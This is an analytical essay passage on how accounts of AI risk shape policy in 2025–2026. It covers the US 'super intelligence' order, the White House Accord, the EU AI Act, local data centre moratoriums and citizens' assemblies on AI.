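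Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" changed no existing legal definition, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*. Earlier rules, contracts and grants kept their wording. The only step towards changing the law was to tell Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to propose a definition for Congress within 60 days, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The only consultation the order mentions is a poll of Trump's followers on social media, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

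Agencies adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) tracked the wording of several official websites. On 2 October, AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". In December, Giella still found both terms on pages from the State and Energy departments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would also keep using it, except when referring to models that come close to deserving the new name.

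A name can still affect a debate without changing the law. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, much as the signers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had. If the government uses almost the same word for spam filters and medical software, a ban on superintelligence may sound like a ban on those too. The White House gave a different reason for the change, saying the new name better captures the technology's promise. Nobody seems to have tested whether the new name has changed support for a ban.

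| Change | What changed in name or tone | What changed in mandate or law | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits, 2023–2026 | Safety, then Action, then Impact | Nothing binding | The international scientific report |
| British institute, February 2025 | "Safety" became "Security" | Less attention to bias, more to crime | Testing of advanced models, without power to compel |
| American orders, January 2025 | "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" gave way to "dominance" | Companies no longer had to report safety tests | Voluntary testing agreements |
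| American institute, June 2025 | "Safety" gave way to "Standards and Innovation" | New work on foreign models and against foreign rules | Voluntary testing before release |
| American order, September 2026 | "AI" became "SI" | An instruction to draft a new definition | The existing definition, rules and contracts |

### How an account enters a policy document

Official accounts may have more influence before governments have settled on a policy. In the 2022 article "Talking AI into Being", Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, said other countries were competing for it, and concluded that national leaders had to act. The futures they promised differed widely, in line with each country's politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach argued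 that governments help bring these futures about by funding them.

If all four governments called AI inevitable, that shared belief cannot explain why one of them regulates more than another. Those differences need another cause, such as existing industries and institutions. The belief could explain why all four strategies leave out the option of not developing some kinds of AI at all.

Af Malmborg (2021), in *EU's Artificial intelligence policy*, suggests that officials rely on such stories because nobody could assign sensible probabilities to what AI would do to Europe. A story about a common future gave the Commission and the member states something to plan around. He calls this "narrative governance" and found it in five Commission documents from 2018 to 2020. He also found what he calls self-authorisation, meaning that the Commission described the challenge in a way that made itself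 the natural centre of Europe's response.

The Commission later became the enforcer of Europe's rules for the most powerful models. But it would probably have had a central role even if its documents had been less striking, because it already enforced competition law and, under the EU treaties, it alone can propose most European laws.

Onur Bakiner's 2023 article on "pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries" covers the next stage, when outsiders could comment on the Commission's draft AI Act. Bakiner studied the draft and 302 responses to it. As the title suggests, participants shared no single picture of AI and its regulation. This is evidence against the idea that one account had captured the process, but it reveals little about whose account won. Everyone was responding to a Commission text that already sorted uses of AI by risk. To measure influence, a researcher would have to compare each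 response with the amendments that lawmakers later adopted.

Such a comparison would also have to cover changes made to the law long after the first draft. The 2021 proposal did not include the duties that now apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful models. Negotiators agreed on those duties in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT.

Fear of extinction may have contributed to those duties. In a review of academic papers on existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the extinction account is already "materializing in policy decisions". They point out that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning before the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Commission later chose Bengio to help lead work on its code of practice for general-purpose models.

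These are good examples of an account reaching officials, but their American examples are weaker. One is SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, which Newsom vetoed after heavy opposition from technology companies. They also say that Vance's ties to Marc Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But powerful people who talk about AI in dramatic terms do not all want the same thing done about it. Andreessen campaigns against AI regulation, and Vance used the Paris summit to dismiss the focus on safety.

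### Securitisation and the race with China

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. Someone with standing declares that something people value, such as a state, faces a threat to its survival. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can do things that normal politics would not allow. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only an attempt at securitisation.

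In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, Jakaria applied the theory to 44 influential academic, policy and media texts from 2019 to 2025. He found that they present AI as an opportunity, a risk or something to control, and concluded that these accounts together shape political priorities. His method does not support that conclusion. He coded the texts for opportunity, risk and control from the start, so he could be expected to find them. Sorting texts also cannot show whether an audience accepted a claim of danger or whether any exceptional measure followed.

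The account of AI as a race with China allows a better test, because its supporters have asked for specific measures. The American government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards. In this account, American leadership is what needs protecting, and the threat is that China will take it.

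Supporters of this account have tried to use it to override state AI laws, with limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump issued an order without Congress, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which tied AI leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains". He wrote that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative" and gave a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. He told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money.

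In the theory's terms, Congress was the audience, and it refused. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws in 2026. Still, the example shows how a story about China can threaten an unrelated rule against biased decisions.

The race account has influenced policy most through export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds, despite the cost to American companies. But policy has not reliably followed the account since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By August it was allowing the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share.

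Officials talked throughout about winning the AI race. Some argued that selling chips would arm a rival, and others that it would keep the rival dependent on American technology. Because the same account supported opposite policies, Nvidia's wish to sell its chips is a better guide than talk of a race to the direction policy took that year.

The race account has more consistently limited what the administration will consider. In a November 2026 television interview quoted by Inside the Suits, Trump said he did not "mind guardrails" unless they put the country "in a deep second position". A one-sided slowdown, or a treaty that America's rivals might break, would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

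Security officials have also gained a leading role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force, and the Pentagon's research chief is one of the vice chairs. So far, though, the task force has mostly asked companies for voluntary commitments. This is an unusual case of securitisation, because the measures are ordinary even though the threat is presented as exceptional.

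### What survived in the White House Accord

In mid-September 2026 a much stronger policy seemed possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. On 15 September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on a bill of their own, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

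A day later, ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate. They argued that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts made binding government standards and mandatory independent audits necessary, and that states should remain free to go further. Even Amodei, the head of a leading company, had just called for a slowdown in his first essay on pacing.

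On 29 September, Trump instead hosted company leaders at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised oversight that includes internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

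The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after the task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

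| Remedy under discussion in September 2026 | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|
| Internal safety teams | In the Accord, due by 31 December |
| Outside auditors | In the Accord, hired by the companies, with no date for results |
| Standards for safety controls | In the Accord, but each company has its own |
| Government power to block a model | In a Senate draft that stalled |
| Legal duty of care | In the same draft |
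| Binding slowdown | Absent from the Accord |

The remedies that survived let each company keep control over what it builds and when it releases it. This is unsurprising, because all six companies had to consent. The agreement could go no further than the least willing one would accept. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Meta had less reason than Anthropic to accept a pause that would preserve the companies' existing ranking. A law could have bound all six without their consent.

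Voluntary outside testing also predated the 2026 agreement. In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained promises of internal and external security tests from seven companies, four of which also signed in 2026. Between the two agreements, the official account changed from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to "dominance" and then to "Super Intelligence", but the American government's preferred policy tool for the most advanced models remained much the same.

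The Accord's promises may have some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. A company that announced an audit and then hid the results could in principle face a similar case, but the commitments are vague, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken them.

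### Stronger law in Europe, weaker promises elsewhere

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

European leaders' language had moved in the opposite direction. At the Paris summit in 2025, von der Leyen promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, and competitiveness became a much larger theme than extinction. The enforcement powers still took effect on the date set in 2024. Once an account of AI risk has been written into law, it can continue to shape policy after its proponents stop repeating it, because repealing the law requires a majority.

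International agreements remain much weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The agreement returned the word "safety" to a Paris document less than two years after the Action Summit, but it set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

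Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The UN's existing scientific panel on AI can assess evidence but cannot inspect a company. Guterres is widely recognized and has a broad claim to speak for countries that were absent from the White House, but he cannot make any of them negotiate.

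| | Who is covered | Legal status | What a company risks by not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU market | Binding | Fines and restrictions on sale |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary | Embarrassment, and possibly an FTC case |
| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries | Voluntary | Embarrassment |
| UN proposal | Potentially every country | Not yet negotiated | Nothing at present |

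### Other explanations for the same decisions

The incidents of July 2026 clearly affected when governments acted. ARI cited them, the Commission sent its questions because of them, and senators of both parties became more interested in safety bills. But governments everywhere faced the same incidents at the same time, so the incidents cannot explain why the EU prepared investigations while the US collected pledges.

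Existing legal powers account for much of that difference. The Commission could act under existing law, whereas American officials who wanted to block a model needed a new law from Congress. Economic interest is a plausible part of why the EU had passed its law, since most companies that the strictest duties affect are American. When European companies stood to lose, their governments were more cautious. In November 2023 France and Germany, the homes of the AI developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the models that AI products are built on. Negotiators adopted binding rules a month later despite that proposal.

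Lobbying can change a law even while a company publicly supports regulation. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately asked European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. The text that Parliament approved did not contain the wording OpenAI opposed. When the report came out, Sam Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Other companies wanted the same change, so OpenAI's request may not have been decisive, but this is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between a company's speeches and a government's.

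Companies also spent heavily before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the Accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The unequal sums suggest that opponents of regulation had an advantage. But we can't tell from them how many votes the money changed, since donors often choose politicians who already agree with them. A legislator may also drop a bill for fear that the committee will spend against them, which would not appear in any spending record.

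Party politics mattered, but Republicans were divided among themselves. Hawley, a Republican, wanted a vote on binding rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive in mid-September because Trump remained opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said their negotiations over a safety bill were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

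The Senate's procedures made delay easy. On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection blocks such a request, so it would have failed even if an account of AI's dangers had persuaded the other 99 senators. Warner did not expect the Senate to meet again until after the elections.

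Legal powers and political procedure explain the strength of the measures better than the prevailing account does. The account seems to have more influence on which measures officials propose and how they justify them. The June order's focus on cybersecurity, the British institute's move away from work on bias and the attack on Colorado's law all fit what officials were saying about AI at the time.

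### How to separate a story from the interests behind it

The most useful cases are those in which an account and a powerful interest favour opposite policies. The security account prevailed in the 2022 chip controls, even though Nvidia and other companies lost sales. Chip sales in 2025 are a less clear case, because Nvidia could use its own version of the race account. The Accord is poor evidence either way, because Trump's wish to win the race and the companies' wish to avoid binding rules both favoured voluntary promises. Either wish alone would probably have led to the same document.

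Drafts of the June 2026 order would also help, because the period of early access was cut from 90 days to 30. If records showed that companies had asked for the cut and officials mentioned China only afterwards, that would suggest the race was used to justify a decision made for other reasons. If no company had requested the cut and officials made it because they feared losing time to China, that would be stronger evidence that the account influenced the decision. The published order doesn't show which of these happened, but meeting logs, marked-up drafts and later testimony could.

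Researchers could also follow one government as its account of AI risk changes while its economic interests stay roughly constant, and check whether the language changed before or after the policy. Britain in early 2025 would suit this method, because its AI industry was much the same in the weeks just before and after its AI institute changed its name. Ministers' papers might show whether ministers had decided to reduce the work on bias before the name change, and whether the new American administration mattered more to them than any argument about AI.

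It may be impossible to separate the influence of accounts from that of interests completely, because accounts also affect what people think their interests are. Af Malmborg notes that under deep uncertainty, people may not know what outcome they want, let alone how to reach it. An executive who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence has a reason to slow down that an executive who doubts this lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, yet in 2026 they disagreed about when federal law should replace state rules on frontier safety. Their finances alone do not obviously explain the difference. Internal documents from before each company took its position might show whether its leaders were calculating costs, worrying about catastrophe, or both.

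## How do people outside industry and expert circles gain a say?

Executives, senators and professional campaigners did most of the public arguing about the decisions of autumn 2026. Many of the people AI harms had little part in the debate, and the remedies that would help them seldom came up.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a contractor's staff in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter to recognise such text. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some former workers later asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. Their work made the product safer for its users, yet people debating AI safety rarely mention minimum pay, counselling or making AI companies answerable for how contractors treat their staff.

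Other people stay silent because they do not know that AI has affected them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes systems that profile prisoners and flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A worker flagged this way needs to know that a program was involved and needs someone to appeal to, and a law about catastrophic risks would provide neither.

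Whole countries are missing too. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Their governments might want affordable computing power, or compensation when a foreign model causes damage at home, and a pledge between the US government and six American companies was unlikely to cover either.

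### The stories that scholars missed

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature, education and ethics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). They asked which accounts of AI dominated public life and which were absent. The scholars described two extremes, in which AI either threatens humanity or solves every problem. They blamed science fiction, the media and the big technology companies, whose leaders they saw as a narrow group of privileged white men.

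Many wanted more stories about ordinary life, such as AI in farming, postal sorting and supply chains, which one expected to be "boring stories". Over half wanted to hear more about art and creativity. One scholar with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars, which their partner hated. Another asked who developers mean by "we" when they ask what "we" want from AI, and suspected it was "just the five of us in a rented office in Silicon Valley".

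Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They also conducted the interviews more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Almost all the scholars they interviewed thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one called the idea of AI substituting for humans "absolute nonsense", a view that is harder to defend now. Academics are also an odd choice to represent people who are rarely heard. The paper's table of missing themes includes dating and meditation but not the workers who label data.

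Ibison's *AI and the power of narratives* summarises four essays from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British poverty charity, that pay more attention to people outside industry and expert circles. Emma Stone writes that millions of people in Britain are missing from both the data and the debate because they lack basic digital skills or connections. Tania Duarte and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia argue that companies have taken over public education about AI because government and charities provide too little of it, and that companies present AI as wholly positive.

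Stanley's *What we don’t talk about when we talk about AI* lists energy, water and badly paid labour among the subjects missing from discussion of AI, but is most original on data. He argues that technology companies have encouraged people to think of data as a personal possession to trade away or protect, which makes individual privacy look like the whole remedy. But one person's data often reveals something about relatives, colleagues or neighbours, so Stanley wants people to treat it as a common good. Remedies could then include data trusts, through which a group decides together who may use its data and on what terms.

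The studies of news coverage support Stanley on the environment, which very few articles about AI's harms mentioned. They support him less on other present harms. He also argues that data trusts are little known because the companies control the story. A simpler reason may be that data trusts are hard to run, since thousands of members have to agree on the terms.

### Stopping a data centre

Opponents of data centres have had more success than any of these groups. They can hear the hum, see the transmission lines and read their electricity bills, so they do not have to predict what AI will do. They can also influence decisions locally, because American cities and counties largely control what developers may build, and the officials who decide face residents at public hearings and elections.

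On 9 June 2026 Seattle's council voted 9 to 0 for a one-year halt to new large data centres, after proposals for five surfaced in April. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) attributes the vote to "immense public outcry". More than 70 American cities and counties already had similar pauses, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026).

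More data centre moratoriums followed that summer. Boulder County's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026) announced a pause of up to six months on both kinds of building. The executive of Montgomery County, Maryland, ordered a six-month moratorium. In *Data Center Legislation*, Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026) asked their fellow council members to put it into law. Hillsboro, the centre of Oregon's computer industry, unanimously adopted a 120-day moratorium, the first in the state (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*).

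Some officials treated such votes as verdicts on AI itself. Seattle councilmember Debora Juarez called hers "Seattle’s position on AI and data centers" and said she would stop both entirely if she could, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). But the ordinance only covers sites with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the load of 16,000 homes. A city can control where data centers are built but not what the models running in them may do, so people who worry about biased decisions or loss of control gain at most some delay.

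The pauses are also temporary, and Hillsboro's was due to end in late November unless the council extended it. Even a refusal may not last. The technology newsletter Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not afford to continue the case. Elsewhere, officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and could not tell residents who the developer was or how much electricity the site would need, which gave developers the kind of advantage that Beck described.

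There is a reasonable case against moratoria. Developers may build elsewhere, perhaps where residents have less say. Data centres can also pay a lot of tax. Gradient Flow reports that Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of about 28,000 people, expected $19.6 million in property tax from Microsoft in 2026. Many newer sites recycle their cooling water, so some fears about water are probably exaggerated, although the demand for electricity is real. The most lasting result of the opposition may be better deals for towns. Two years ago companies were asking towns for tax breaks, and some local officials now think they can refuse and demand community benefits instead.

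### The pope's moral authority

Pope Leo XIV's standing in the AI debate comes from leading about 1.4 billion Catholics, many of whom live in countries with no frontier AI company. Soon after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. He said AI raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, as Newsweek reported in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*.

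On 30 October the Pope told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also said many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

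If the principles are already known, not applying them is a moral and political failure, and a priest or a truck driver is entitled to judge it. Everyone might have to wait for specialists if the principles still had to be discovered.

But general principles leave the hard choices open. People who all accept human oversight can still disagree about whether a commander who approves a hundred machine-selected targets an hour is exercising enough of it. There is also no clear evidence so far that the pope's words have led to a particular law. *Rerum Novarum* encouraged Catholic trade unions and later Christian democratic parties, but this took decades and depended on organisations with members. The Church's moral standing is also weaker than it was, partly because of its abuse scandals.

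### A citizens' assembly in Snohomish County

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot so that the group resembles the population. Members don't need a grievance or a position of moral authority to take part, and they study a subject before making recommendations. In spring 2026 Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly on its own use of AI.

The fullest account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by the local radio station KNKX. The station's earlier reporting with Cascade PBS on how local officials used ChatGPT had helped prompt the assembly, and its reporter also spoke to the members.

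Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the assembly's organisers posted 15,000 letters. To reach people without a permanent address, they also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers. From those who replied, they chose a demographically representative group, which included a social worker, a retired engineer and a police officer in training. Members met for about 40 hours over three weekends. They received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare.

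KNKX reported 29 assembly members, but National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, published by the organisers, gives 40. The smaller number fits the final vote better, because one proposal received 79 percent. That matches 23 votes out of 29, while no whole number of votes out of 40 rounds to 79 percent.

The assembly's speakers included university experts in law and technology, leaders of AI companies, a city councillor who works for Dell, and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway who was in town by chance. Members also acted out scenes, such as a heart attack victim trying to get help from an automated operator that was slow to understand. County employees did not take part. The county executive's office said this protected the assembly's independence, but several members wanted to question the people they were writing policy for.

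The members voted anonymously by phone, and 35 recommendations got the 80 percent needed to pass. They asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to ensure that people always make the final decisions, and to give residents legal recourse if their data leaks. They also wanted an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county staff. A proposal to stop the county from using AI to replace an entire department or type of job got 79 percent, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

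Some members changed their minds. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had arrived hoping to make the county more efficient, began to consider social effects and fairness as well. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that AI could help with translation. These accounts come from a few people who talked to a reporter. A survey before and after would be better evidence, and an outside group planned to evaluate the process.

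The county council had agreed beforehand to receive the assembly's recommendations and respond to them. It received the report on 8 July, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that it recognised the assembly's work. A HeraldNet editorial published before the assembly met, *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, had said the council would explain which proposals it would adopt and why. The council does not appear to have published such an explanation by early December.

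### Who chose the question and the experts?

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* reports that the organisers asked how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". That question assumes that the county will use AI and that efficiency is the aim. One member, looking at a list of the county's existing AI tools, asked why the members were there if the county was already using such tools.

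Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" when members raised the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organising group, answered that they had to keep to what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put them in an appendix.

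Yet the county did control an important part of that subject. On 24 June, two weeks before the council received the assembly's report, Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* (2026) halted new data centre applications in the areas the county governs. The pause was to last at least six months (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Nothing suggests that Rhodes's appendix caused it. The council had acted through ordinary local politics on a subject that the assembly's facilitators had treated as a digression.

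A Swiss assembly raises the question of who briefs the members. In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, gave the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI projects, and spoke again on the second day. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the resulting 20 proposals. One is to give AI research lasting public funding, with EPFL named as an example of a possible recipient. In an exit survey, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

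This does not prove that the organisers steered them. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were the most trusted institutions in the centre's earlier survey. The members also proposed taxing companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, which no AI company would have suggested. But people rarely notice a perspective that nobody has presented, so the neutrality rating is weak evidence of balance. In the earlier survey, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members asked for limits on AI's autonomous decisions in their preamble, but none of their proposals deals directly with loss of control.

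An organiser's interests do not determine the result either. In Ireland, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry ran a citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in health care, and the jury called for strong legislation (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025)). Organisers could reduce doubts about their influence by letting critics choose some of the speakers and letting jury members change the question.

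### The case against lay participation

Assemblies are slow. The Snohomish assembly delivered its findings about 11 months after the news reports that prompted it, while only 17 days separated Amodei's first essay on pacing from the White House Accord. If an assembly had been called after the incidents of July 2026, its organizers would probably still have been sending out invitations when governments and companies made their first decisions.

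Many technical questions also need specialists. In Snohomish, some members wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15 percent, and others preferred a limit of 5 percent. Neither figure means much until somebody specifies which errors count. At a 5 percent error rate, a translation tool that gets words slightly wrong may still be useful, but a tool that misdirects emergency calls is dangerous. Even Xiyue (2026), who supports assemblies, thinks some decisions about AI suit them better than others (*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*).

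But specialists cannot tell residents how much error they ought to tolerate, or for whose benefit. Al Hleileh, a company founder who addressed the Snohomish assembly, said members asked what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, and whether they would ever know if an algorithm had influenced a decision about them. He said people who work in government technology do not usually ask him these questions.

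The most serious objection is that public participation can be just for show. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described consulting people without giving them power over the outcome as tokenism. President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. When the convention's members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10. By contrast, Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion recommended changing the constitution, which required a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018.

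Random selection also does little for small groups. A community that makes up 3 percent of the population can expect about one seat in 29, and an assembly in Washington State won't include a data labeller from Nairobi. Public Voices in AI, a British research project, instead funded work led by groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network and the Workers' Observatory. Such work can't claim to represent everyone, but it gives a say to the people with the most at stake.

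Some campaigners want to bring public deliberation to where the largest decisions about AI are made. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to include citizens' assemblies in the UN's talks on AI governance, which could give a say to people whose countries have no AI industry. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This independence would help keep company and government assumptions out of the deliberation, but the members would still need a government or a company to act on their decisions.
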